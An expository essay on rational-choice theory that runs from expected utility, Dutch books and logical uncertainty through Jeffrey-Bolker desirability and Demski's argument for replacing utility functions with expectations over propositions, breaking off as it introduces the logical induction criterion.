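# Logical induction and unexploitable expectations in place of a utility function

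## Expected utility, Dutch books and logical uncertainty

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) by a probability distribution, which gives the agent's confidence in each way things might turn out, and a utility function, which assigns every complete outcome a number for how good it is. Logical induction, a more recent theory from 2016, concerns only the probabilities. It describes how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign them to mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute. Its methods also suggest a way to drop the utility function and keep only expectations of how good things are. This section explains why anyone would want to do that, by covering where the utility function comes from and how far betting arguments can guide an agent without one.

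### Expected utility

The organiser of a village fair must choose between a field and a hall. She puts the chance of rain at 30 percent. A dry fair in the field is worth 10 to her, a wet one 0, and a fair in the hall 6 whatever the weather. Those numbers are her utility function. To get the expected utility of each option she multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds the results:

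- Field: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Hall: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6

So she should take the field. If a new forecast puts the chance of rain at 50 percent, the field's expected utility drops to 5 and she should take the hall. At 40 percent the two options tie.

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on how things turn out. The utility of a fair in the field is a random variable because it is 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day. If the organiser thinks a dry day is 70% likely, the expected utility is 7, which is an average over the possibilities, and no actual fair will be worth 7. This average changes when the organiser's beliefs about the weather change, but the utilities of 10 and 0 do not. In the textbook picture, therefore, the utilities are fixed and the agent calculates its expectations from them.

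The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for ranking options by an average in 1944. The economist John Quiggin describes their method in *Expected utility* (2002). When the probabilities are known, the method assigns a number to each outcome and evaluates a prospect by the probability-weighted mean. This requires cardinal utilities, which means that the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. The organiser needs to know more than that the hall ranks between a dry field and a wet one, because if the hall were worth 9 instead of 6, her choice would flip even though the order of the three outcomes would be the same.

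Von Neumann and Morgenstern supported the method with a theorem that places four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent can compare any two gambles. Its preferences never form a cycle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it values some mixture of A and C exactly as much as B. If it prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. Any agent that meets these conditions ranks gambles as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function except for the zero point and unit, which are arbitrary.

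This theorem takes the probabilities as given, like the odds on a fair roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage did without that assumption. He began with preferences between acts whose results depend on facts the agent does not know. He proved that, under a longer list of conditions, these preferences alone determine both a probability distribution and a utility function. His probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes both readings of probability, as objective chances and as degrees of belief, and treats the formalism as neutral between them.

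Both theorems show that there is a utility function that fits the agent's preferences, but not that the agent stores such a function or that any machine could compute it.

### Dutch books

Savage derived probabilities from preferences. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s derived them from the requirement that a person avoid sets of bets that are certain to lose money.

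Suppose that an agent's confidence in a claim is the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. In an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, someone who gives heads a probability of ½ values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. Now suppose an agent pays 60 cents for a ticket on rain tomorrow and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends $1.20 to receive $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent at its own prices, that together lose it money whatever happens.

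The agent also loses money if its prices are too low. If it values each ticket at 40 cents, a bookie can buy both from it for 80 cents and collect $1. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1, which matches the rule of probability that the chances of a claim and its denial sum to 1.

Another rule, which will be important later, is that P(A) must be no greater than P(B) whenever A implies B. For example, let A be "it rains all day tomorrow" and B be "it rains at some point tomorrow", and suppose the agent prices A at 60 cents and B at 50. The bookie sells the agent the ticket on A, buys from it the ticket on B, and is 10 cents ahead. If it rains all day, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it stays dry, neither pays. If it rains for only part of the day, only the ticket on B pays, and the agent owes the bookie a further dollar. The agent therefore loses at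 least 10 cents in every case, which it would have avoided by obeying the rule.

Obeying the laws of probability is also enough to rule out a Dutch book. If an agent buys or sells a finite set of tickets at prices that satisfy these laws, each trade has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities, and so does the whole set. A set of trades that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no such set can exist at these prices.

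Philosophers dispute what the Dutch book argument proves. Ramsey mentioned the book only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. Several critics object that losing money is a practical misfortune and gives no reason to think the beliefs themselves are wrong. According to the philosopher Joseph Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti himself worried that the utility of money is not proportional to the amount, and that people who face a bookie have reasons to hide their real opinions. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti treated betting as a way to measure confidence and never as a definition of it. A loss also hurts only an agent that already values money, which becomes a problem once value itself is in question.

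Coherence, the usual word for immunity to Dutch books, is also a weak demand. An agent can be 99 percent sure that the moon will crash tomorrow and still be coherent, provided it prices every other bet consistently with that belief. Hájek, in a passage that Berkovitz quotes, complains that coherence permits states of belief "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz replies that de Finetti also required probabilities to come from rigorous inductive reasoning on all the available information. That may well be right about de Finetti, but the betting argument alone still gives no reason to reject the agent's belief about the moon.

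### De Finetti's previsions

Textbooks usually define probability first and then define expected value as a probability-weighted sum. De Finetti instead took expectation, which he called "prevision", as the basic notion. In betting terms, an agent's prevision of a quantity X is the price at which it will buy or sell a contract that pays X dollars. A probability is then the prevision of a quantity that is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false.

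The rules for previsions follow from the same kind of sure loss. Suppose the agent prices a $1 ticket on rain on Saturday at 50 cents, a $1 ticket on rain on Sunday at 60 cents, and a contract that pays $1 for each rainy day of the weekend at 90 cents. A bookie sells it the two tickets for $1.10 and buys the contract from it for 90 cents. Whatever the agent collects on the tickets it must hand over on the contract, so it is 20 cents down in any weather. To be safe, it has to price the contract at $1.10. In general, the prevision of a sum must equal the sum of the previsions:

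P(X + Y) = P(X) + P(Y)

and the prevision of a quantity must lie between the smallest and the largest value that the quantity could take.

The agent in this example never had to assign a probability to rain on both days. The textbook definition requires one, because it calculates the expected number of rainy days as the probability of exactly one plus twice the probability of two. De Finetti's agent prices the quantity directly, and the only requirement is that no combination of bets at its prices guarantees it a loss.

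This makes de Finetti the forerunner of the proposal to drop the utility function. If X is "how good things turn out to be", then a prevision of X is an expected utility, and an agent can have one without having a utility function. De Finetti did not go that far himself. According to Berkovitz, he discussed decisions using a theory in which agents have ordinary subjective utilities and maximise their expectation. He also assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify, a restriction that most of his interpreters overlook. The restriction is natural for a theory of prices, since nobody can lose money on a bet that can never be settled, but it is hard to reconcile with having previsions for a quantity like the goodness of an outcome, which no instrument measures.

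### Logical uncertainty

All these arguments assume that the agent can see what its claims imply. This assumption is harmless for bets on the weather, but it leads to absurd results in mathematics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire and runs a known program. An observer might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. She can only find out how the coin fell by looking, and she can then use Bayes' theorem to revise her probabilities. But she might also know the input and still be unsure of the output, because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and she has not done the calculation. She could resolve this uncertainty by thinking, without any new observation. Uncertainty of this second kind, about what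 follows from what one already knows, is called logical uncertainty.

Probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that B is true. Because B is then a mathematical truth, there is no possible case in which 1+1=2 holds and B fails, so "1+1=2" implies B in the logician's sense. A claim can be no more probable than anything it implies, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of 1+1=2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its denial, and B must have probability zero. Either way, a coherent reasoner cannot give B a probability of one in ten, as almost anybody would. The same argument applies to every theorem, however long its proof, so an ideal reasoner is equally certain of all of them. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

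Mathematicians do not and could not reason like that. Yuan Qiaochu's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) points out that they hold sensible graded opinions on unsettled questions. For example, a large number N that nobody has tested for factors has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>. Yuan also explains that a coherent reasoner's probabilities amount to a distribution over all the structures in which the axioms hold. A provable statement holds in every such structure, so it gets probability 1. The reasoner can therefore be uncertain only about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, which excludes statements about particular digits of pi.

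The betting argument has the same fault. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, the philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. If the agent pays 10 cents for a ticket on B, and the bookie has computed that the digit is not a 7, the ticket cannot pay out in any possible case. By the strict definition this is a Dutch book, even though the price was reasonable for an agent that had not computed the digit.

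The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. The philosopher Ian Hacking made another attempt in 1967. Such relaxations suspend the rule about implication until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. The reasoner no longer has to be omniscient, but the rule doesn't constrain its probabilities before the proof, which is when it needs them. It could be 99 percent sure that the digit is a 7, for no reason, until it finished the calculation. Hacking and later Eells also wanted a weaker version of the Dutch-book test. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt that idea, though they find Hacking's own methods unsatisfactory.

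"Logical Induction" keeps the bets but restricts the bookie to strategies that can be computed in polynomial time. A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops and prints the right output. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is ten thousand steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10<sup>30</sup>, so computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time strategy can exploit, where to exploit means, roughly, to win without limit while risking only a limited amount. A bookie who knows one digit of pi can still take 10 cents from it, but no efficient method lets him keep doing this digit after digit for unlimited profit.

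In 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agency, applied the same standard to value in his post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He rejected the assumption that utility must be a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. He proposed that an agent keep expectations about how good things are and revise them in any way it likes, so long as no bookie can exploit them too easily. A "logically uncertain variable" replaces the utility function. This is a quantity whose definition fixes its value, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

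## Putting utility on propositions instead of world-histories

The organiser of the village fair attached her numbers to short descriptions of outcomes, such as "a dry fair in the field", and ignored everything else that might be true that day. A single utility function for all of an agent's choices needs fuller descriptions, and the fullest possible one describes the whole universe. Demski's case against utility functions starts with the problems that descriptions of the whole universe cause.

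### Reductive utility

Demski gives the name "reductive utility" to a view with three tenets:

- A rational agent's beliefs are about which world-history is the actual one, where a world-history is a complete description of how the universe goes, in physical terms.
- A utility function, which gives every world-history a number, represents the agent's preferences.
- That utility function is computable.

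He admits in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that he had encountered the full view only in conversation, but he expects many people to hold much of it.

The idea that beliefs are about world-histories comes from ordinary physicalism. On this view, a long list of independent statements about some basic stuff, such as particles or fields, determines everything else. For example, a list that gives the position and momentum of every particle also determines where the chairs are. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called such a description, which belongs to nobody's standpoint, the "view from nowhere". Demski allows the physicalist a few additions, such as beliefs about where in the universe one is.

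If utility depends on the world-history, an agent can care about things it will never observe. For example, a father can want his daughter to be happy abroad, not just to receive cheerful letters from her. But a complete physical description of the world must then determine its value. If there are moral facts, they have to follow from the physical ones. And if the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function must contain some method of identifying them from a description of particles.

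The usual argument for a computable utility function is that the agent has to use it. If the agent chooses by feeding possible futures into a black box and looking for the highest score, it can't use a box that never returns a score. It is also hard to see how a brain could have uncomputable preferences if a computer could simulate that brain.

One commenter on Demski's post found this argument weak because people constantly pursue goals they cannot evaluate. A general can see that holding a bridge improves his chances of winning the war, even if he can't calculate those chances from everything he knows. Demski largely agreed, but he pointed out that an agent has to get such shortcuts somehow. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned its rough valuations of positions from feedback, which required a way to score finished games. One might therefore still think that an agent needs to be able to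 score finished world-histories, even if it rarely does so.

### Why a computable utility function must be continuous

We can make the computability requirement exact by writing a world-history as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, in which each digit records whether one basic physical statement is true. A utility function U is computable if some program, given any world-history and margin of error ε, prints a number within ε of the history's utility and stops.

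A program that stops has read only finitely many digits. Suppose that, given the history ω, it looks no further than the first k digits and prints the number q. If ω′ is any other history with the same first k digits, the program goes through the same steps and prints q again. Both utilities are within ε of q, and therefore

|U(ω) − U(ω′)| ≤ 2ε

This is a form of continuity. For any degree of precision, finitely many facts about a history are enough to determine its utility to that precision.

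Many utility functions pass this test. Suppose a pleasant first day adds ½ to the total, a pleasant second day ¼, a pleasant third day ⅛, and so on. After reading the first ten days of the string, a program can compute the total to within about 0.001, because this discounting keeps all later days together from adding more than that.

Demski's example of a function that fails is a version of the procrastination paradox. An agent has a button that it may press on any day. The history has utility 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Delaying the press by one day doesn't change the utility, but delaying it forever lowers the utility by 20. We can write each history as a string with a 1 on the day of the press and 0s elsewhere.

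Suppose a program could calculate this utility to within 1. Given the string of all 0s, it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 and stop after reading finitely many days, say a thousand. If the agent instead first presses the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand 0s and prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10. The same problem arises however many days the program reads, because no finite stretch of unpressed days determines the value.

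Only the all-zero history causes trouble. On every other history, a program can search for the 1, print 10 when it finds it, and stop. Including the agent's source code in the history would not help in general, because no method can determine for every program whether it will ever take a given step.

A different encoding of the histories might solve the problem. One could add a digit at the front that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does, so that the program would need to read only that digit. Demski considered this in the discussion and found that some strings would then describe no history. For example, a 1 followed by 0s forever would mean that the agent presses the button but not on any day. He challenged his critics to find a code that makes the example computable, covers every history and contains no invalid strings. He also thought that a reductionist should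 dislike the extra digit, because reductionists think the basic physical facts are already the proper description of the universe.

The requirement also rules out the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. A continuous function on the set of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s has a largest value, but the prizes in this game grow without limit. Wanting somebody to press a button eventually is not obviously irrational. Defenders of reductive utility may be glad to avoid both paradoxes, but that convenience is not a good enough reason to forbid the preference. Demski takes the button example as a reason to give up the reductive view, at least for anyone who thinks the preference is legitimate.

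### Value without complete outcomes

Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduces it with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, "a refreshing swim with friends". Savage needed outcomes to have a value that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. But how much a swimmer wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and cramp is worse if she is likely to drown. The value of any outcome depends in this way on what might follow from it. Broome grants that complete possible worlds, which reductive utility uses as outcomes, might escape this regress, but Jeffrey instead did without final outcomes.

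In Jeffrey's theory, an agent assigns probabilities and values to propositions. A proposition is anything the agent can think about that can be true or false, such as *the button is never pressed* or *there is a chair in the hall*. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later forum post that compares Jeffrey's theory with Savage's, adds propositions about the agent's own acts and future beliefs. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so if A and B are among them, "not A", "A or B" and "A and B" are too.

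Textbooks usually start with a set of complete worlds and treat each proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. But an algebra of propositions can be defined without worlds. A world would be a proposition specific enough to settle every question, and there may be no such proposition. Propositions about chairs also have the same standing as propositions about quarks, since the agent infers both chairs and quarks from experience. This helps an agent whose theory of physics changes. If its values were attached to arrangements of particles, and it then learned that the universe consists of fields, it would have to rebuild its utility function from scratch. An agent that values the propositions it thinks about, such as that its friends are well, could keep valuing them.

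Jeffrey's word for the value of a proposition is desirability. It measures how good the agent expects things to be if the proposition is true, or how welcome the news of its truth would be. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, suppose the swimmer gives probability 0.02 to swimming and getting cramp, with desirability −40, and probability 0.18 to swimming without cramp, with desirability 10. The desirability of swimming is then

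(0.02 × −40 + 0.18 × 10) / 0.20 = 5

The −40 is also an average. It might combine a 0.002 chance of drowning, with desirability −400, and a 0.018 chance of a cramp that passes, with desirability 0. If the swimmer learns that the water is warm and therefore lowers their estimate of the chance of cramp on a swim from 10 percent to 2 percent, the desirability of swimming rises from 5 to 9.

The textbook approach calculates such averages from the utilities of worlds. Jeffrey's rule only requires the numbers to be consistent with each other, and the agent may start from any of them. It can judge the swim as a whole, or divide it into cases, judge each one, and combine the results. If the two judgements disagree, the agent has to revise something, but neither judgement automatically takes priority. Demski says the agent only needs to know how to evaluate events. He finds it hard to believe that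 people have utility functions, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

Acts are propositions too, so the desirability of an act is how welcome the news of performing it would be, which may differ from how much good the act would do. Broome regards this as a serious objection to using Jeffrey's theory to make decisions, but not to using it as an account of value.

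### From preferences to numbers

Like Savage, Bolker began with preferences and derived probabilities and utilities from them. His paper *A simultaneous axiomatization of utility and subjective probability* (1967) proves one theorem showing that suitable probabilities and utilities exist and another showing how far the preferences determine them. The agent must be able to compare any two propositions other than the contradiction, and its preferences must be free of cycles and satisfy a continuity condition. Broome explains two further axioms.

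The averaging axiom says that if A and B are incompatible, the agent ranks "A or B" between them. If the swimmer prefers a swim without cramp to a swim with cramp, a swim with or without cramp must rank between the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixtures is much stronger because it covers gambles with any probabilities, whereas Jeffrey's theory uses the probabilities the agent already assigns to A and B.

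The impartiality axiom lets us infer probabilities from preferences. Suppose A and B are equally good, with desirability 10, and C is incompatible with both and has desirability 0. If A and C each have probability 0.2 and B has probability 0.6, then "A or C" has desirability 5 and "B or C" has desirability 7.5. We can infer from the agent's preference for "B or C" that it thinks B more likely than A. If it thought A and B equally likely, it would be indifferent between the two combinations. The axiom requires this test for equal probability to give the same result whichever third proposition we use, provided it is not as good as A and B. Broome finds this a little unsatisfactory, because the test makes sense only to someone who already accepts that values average in this way. He makes the same complaint about the corresponding postulate in Savage.

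From these axioms Bolker proved that there are two quantities, a probability P and a second quantity ν, which both add up over incompatible propositions and whose ratio gives the agent's ranking:

des(A) = ν(A) / P(A)

We can think of ν as probability multiplied by desirability. In the swimming example, ν is −0.8 for a swim with cramp and 1.8 for a swim without, which add up to 1.0 for swimming. Dividing by the probability of swimming, 0.2, gives 5 again. The averaging rule therefore adds two quantities and then divides. Proving that these quantities exist is much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that there seems to be no introduction to the proof for students.

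The theorem has an advantage over Savage's because the agent never has to rank gambles that it considers impossible. Savage's agent must have preferences about acts that tie any outcome to any state, such as one that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads, even though nobody believes a coin can do that. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that the agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what. The philosopher James Joyce, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), also objects to Savage's "constant acts", which produce the same outcome whatever happens. A 2018 result by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, cited in the Encyclopedia's notes, reduces the contrast between the theories because it needs only two constant acts to get essentially what Savage wanted.

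### Propositions without atoms

Bolker assumed that the algebra is atomless, meaning that every proposition except the contradiction splits into at least two more specific ones. "I swim and get cramp" splits according to whether I drown, and each part splits again, without end. So no proposition describes a single complete world, because that proposition could not be split. Every proposition's desirability is an average over more specific cases, and there is no bottom level on which all the others depend.

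No actual person has thought of infinitely many propositions, so Joyce reads the assumption as a requirement on how a person could extend her preferences. She need not already have an opinion on every refinement of "I swim", but it should be possible to add refinements without changing the preferences she has. Demski defended the assumption in a similar way, arguing that an agent never finishes imagining a world because it can always add another fact. He would count even the claim that there is nothing else to know as one more proposition.

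The averaging axiom also excludes propositions with probability zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as good as A, so it could not rank strictly between A and B. Bolker avoided this problem by leaving such propositions out of the algebra. An agent that keeps "I never press the button" in its algebra must therefore give it positive probability.

The button example alone does not fit Bolker's assumption. If the agent can press the button only once, "I press it on day 3" settles every fact about the button and cannot be split into more specific propositions. Adding unrelated facts, such as the results of endless coin tosses, can fix this. Another option is to weaken the assumption, as Domotor (1978) did in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*. His conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a representation of Jeffrey's kind, whereas atomlessness is a convenience for the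 proof. However, the paper uses an extension of the real numbers that contains infinitely small quantities. Bolker's assumption matters only for deriving probabilities and desirabilities from preferences. An agent that already has them can apply the averaging rule to an algebra with atoms.

### What preferences leave open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves only the zero point and unit of utility arbitrary. Bolker's leaves more open, including some of the probabilities. Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, are thinking about the weather on a holiday:

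| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's probability | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ada's desirability | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ben's probability | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Ben's desirability | 4/3 | 0 | −4 |

Ben thinks rain is half as likely as Ada does and minds it twice as much, but they rank every proposition about the weather in the same order. "Sun or cloud" comes to 2/3 for Ada and 4/7 for Ben, below sun and above cloud for both. "Cloud or rain" comes to −2/3 for Ada and −4/5 for Ben, between cloud and rain for both. "Sun or rain" comes to 0 for both and ties with cloud. The rankings match because probability times desirability is the same for both people in every column. The ranking does not determine how to divide that product into a probability and a desirability.

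The general rule for getting from one acceptable description to another is

des′ = (a·des + b) / (c·des + d)

P′ = P·(c·des + d)

Mathematicians call the first formula a fractional linear transformation. The constants must keep every probability positive, make the probabilities add up to 1, and preserve the order of the desirabilities, which requires ad − bc to be positive. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = ¼ and d = 1 turns Ada's numbers into Ben's. When c is 0, the formula allows only the familiar changes of unit and zero point.

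Ada's and Ben's preferences would differ over an impossible gamble. Suppose a fair coin could bring sun on heads and rain on tails. Ada would value the toss at 0 and be indifferent between it and a cloudy day, while Ben would value it at −4/3 and choose the cloudy day. Savage's theory uses preferences about such gambles to determine the probabilities. Jeffrey's theory doesn't use them, so it can't determine the probabilities.

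The preferences do fix the probabilities in one case, when the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because any value of c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. Theories that allow arbitrary gambles have to exclude unlimited utilities, since otherwise one could build a St Petersburg game with infinite value. Jeffrey's theory can permit unlimited desirabilities because nobody can assign the prizes whatever probabilities the game requires. Broome notes, however, that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explains intuitively what would be special about such an agent's preferences.

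The lack of uniqueness is a weakness if the aim is to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. It matters less for Demski's proposal, in which the agent has probabilities and expectations from the start. Joyce also thinks it is wrong to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire, and would add separate conditions on belief.

### The button again

The agent with the button now needs a probability for "I press the button at some point", which it can revise each day. It no longer needs a program that evaluates whole histories. Demski suggests starting with probability ½ for never pressing it and dividing the other ½ among the days, with each day getting half as much as the day before. The chance of pressing on day t is then ½ × 2<sup>−t</sup>, which is ¼ for day 1 and ⅛ for day 2.

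After n days without a press, the agent has ruled out the first n days. The remaining days had a total probability of ½ × 2<sup>−n</sup>, and "never" still has its original ½. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the agent will ever press is

(½ × 2<sup>−n</sup>) / (½ × 2<sup>−n</sup> + ½) = 1 / (1 + 2<sup>n</sup>)

If this chance is p, the agent's expectation is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10:

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected value |
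|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

These numbers satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, there is a ¼ chance that the agent presses on day 1, which makes the value 10, and a ¾ chance that it does not, which makes the value −3.33. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, which is the value at the start. After one unpressed day, the chance of a press on day 2 is 1/6, and 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × −6 = −3.33. Today's value is always the average of tomorrow's possible values, so the agent never expects to change its mind in a particular direction.

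Every number in the table can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but no program can calculate the utility function behind them. The program would have to approximate the value of the all-zero history, and no finite number of days is enough to determine that. The agent only has to estimate how good things look after the days it has seen. As days pass without a press, its estimate approaches −10 without ever reaching it.

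In this simple case the agent would press the button at once, since a press guarantees 10. Demski does not claim to have solved the procrastination paradox, which originally concerned what an agent can prove about its own future behaviour. The calculation also depends on a convenient choice of probabilities, and a reviewer of the post pointed out that for some other choices no program can compute the chance of a press.

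Demski said in the discussion that Jeffrey's theory does not require countable additivity, the rule that the probability of "I press at some point" must equal the infinite sum of the probabilities for the separate days. An agent cannot enforce that rule by checking finitely many propositions. Demski's claim fits Domotor's version of the theory better than Bolker's, because Bolker's continuity condition reintroduces the rule.

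Giving it up changes the button example. Suppose the agent keeps the same probabilities for the separate days, which sum to ½, but gives "I press at some point" a probability of 0.9 and "never" 0.1. The extra 0.4 belongs to no particular day, so passing a day without pressing never removes any of it. As unpressed days go by, the probability of an eventual press falls towards 0.8 but never below it, and the agent's expected value stays at 6 or more however long it waits. Each day's expected value still equals the probability-weighted average of its possible values the next day. Finite consistency therefore allows an agent to stay optimistic forever about a button that it never presses.

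### Do uncomputable utilities matter?

Several commenters thought Demski had made the button problem look harder than it is. One proposed a utility function with only two outcomes, "the agent presses the button" and "the agent never does", worth 10 and −10. A program can easily evaluate that function. The agent then needs only the probability of each outcome, which it can obtain by any method.

Demski answered that two outcomes are too few to describe what the agent sees, which is whether it has pressed the button today. He also offered a harder case, in which each day brings its own reward. The rewards matter less than the button, but the agent wants as much reward as possible provided that it eventually presses. This case does not really defeat the proposal, because an outcome could combine whether the button is ever pressed with the total reward, and the utility function would again be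 simple. His better reply was that the commenter had already abandoned the reductive view under attack, in which utility is a function of the same world-histories that the agent's beliefs are about. A function of two propositions, combined with probabilities that come from elsewhere, is close to what Jeffrey recommends.

Another commenter thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory described his own thinking better. When he considers an action, he asks what is likely to happen and how good that would be, and Jeffrey's theory seemed to him to pretend that he doesn't. Demski replied that in Savage's theory an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, which is far more than anyone imagines. Savage applied his theory to "small worlds", such as the decision whether to break another egg into an omelette. An agent that uses many small worlds has to enlarge them when they prove too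 small and keep them consistent with one another, and Demski argued that by then its reasoning looks much like Jeffrey's. The commenter was not persuaded. He observed that one can understand a bell curve without imagining every number on it, and said that one can think about a range of outcomes in the same way. A third participant examined how he was choosing between a video game, some work and the piano, and found no separate step at which he applied values to what he imagined, so introspection does not seem to settle the matter.

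Another suggestion was to keep the utility function but relax the requirement that it be computable. A function is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually converge on the right value, even though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The button's utility function is limit-computable because a program can guess −10 until it reads a 1, then guess 10 from then on. This shows that one can drop computability and still attach utility to world-histories. But the guesses are a poor guide to action. After one unpressed day, the program guesses −10, the same as after a thousand, while the agent in the table has an expectation of −3.33, which it can compare with its expectations for other actions. The commenter who first raised the idea wanted guesses with better properties than convergence, and took logical inductors as the model.

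The strongest criticism came from the reviewer, who doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Theorists do not yet understand agents with computable utility functions, and the reviewer saw little point in generalising before they do. Discontinuous utility functions can also leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth −10. Whatever day the agent chooses, waiting one more day would be better.

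Demski replied that when no plan is best, an agent should aim to limit its losses. In this example, an agent that presses the button on day 100 gives up at most 0.01. He also wanted a theory broad enough to include preferences that people actually have. Someone may value the world in both an economist's terms and a hippie's, and may never finish reconciling the two into a final list of things for a utility function to be about. The reviewer thought it made more sense to say that such a person's values change over time. Demski conceded that he had not tested his hunch that the wider class of preferences would lead to better results.

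The reviewer agreed that tying utility to microscopic physics is a mistake, but thought this could be fixed without giving up the utility function. One can define utility over people and other familiar things, and treat physics as a more detailed account of how they behave. A theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism takes this kind of approach, though it replaces ordinary expectations with more cautious ones. If it works, changes in physical theory give no reason to abandon utility functions, and Demski's argument has to rely on the button example and similar preferences.

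Demski still maintained that Jeffrey's framework is more general. Anyone with probabilities and a utility function can calculate the desirability of every proposition. He had heard of a method for getting from desirabilities back to a utility function, but he hadn't found it, and as he understood it, the method doesn't show how to construct the function. In the button example, an agent can calculate its expectations even though the utility function behind them is uncomputable. Demski acknowledged that he hadn't worked out the general comparison in detail.

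He also conceded that, despite the post's title, he had not made much of a case against utility functions, and had shown only that there is a plausibly more useful alternative to one view that includes them. In a later comment he separated three claims that he had combined into what he called a "false dichotomy": that beliefs can attach directly to propositions, that utility can too, and that an uncomputable function on worlds seems less strange once expectations come first. He credited Jeffrey with most of the insights.

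Another commenter pointed out that Jeffrey's theory also has a gap. Its agent changes its initial probabilities only when it learns that some proposition is true, but people also change their minds by thinking. Suppose the agent knows its own program, and the program will press the button on day 40. The laws of probability require logical omniscience, so the agent must be certain from the start that it will press on day 40. An agent that starts with a probability of ½ for never pressing breaks those laws, and it needs a standard for its beliefs that allows for calculations it has not yet done.

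## The exploitability test for beliefs

The agent with the button needs a sensible price for a ticket on "I press the button on day 40" before it has run its own program that far. Garrabrant and colleagues propose the logical induction criterion as a test for such prices. It applies to a whole infinite history of daily price lists, which passes if no efficient betting strategy can exploit it.

### Prices, proofs and truth assignments

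In this theory, a market is a program that takes a day n and a sentence φ of some formal language and prints a price P<sub>n</sub>(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. Like the tickets in a Dutch book, a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner behind the market must buy or sell it at the listed price.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet of prices, with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner has to write its prices down because knowing how to answer a question is different from having answered it. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but have to count before they can say the same of a sum of fourteen ones. The spreadsheet records what the reasoner thinks so far, not what it could work out with more time.

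Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that adds sentences to a finite list every day and never removes any. Let D<sub>n</sub> be the list on day n. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually gets onto the list, but one with a long proof gets there late, and the reasoner has to price it in the meantime.

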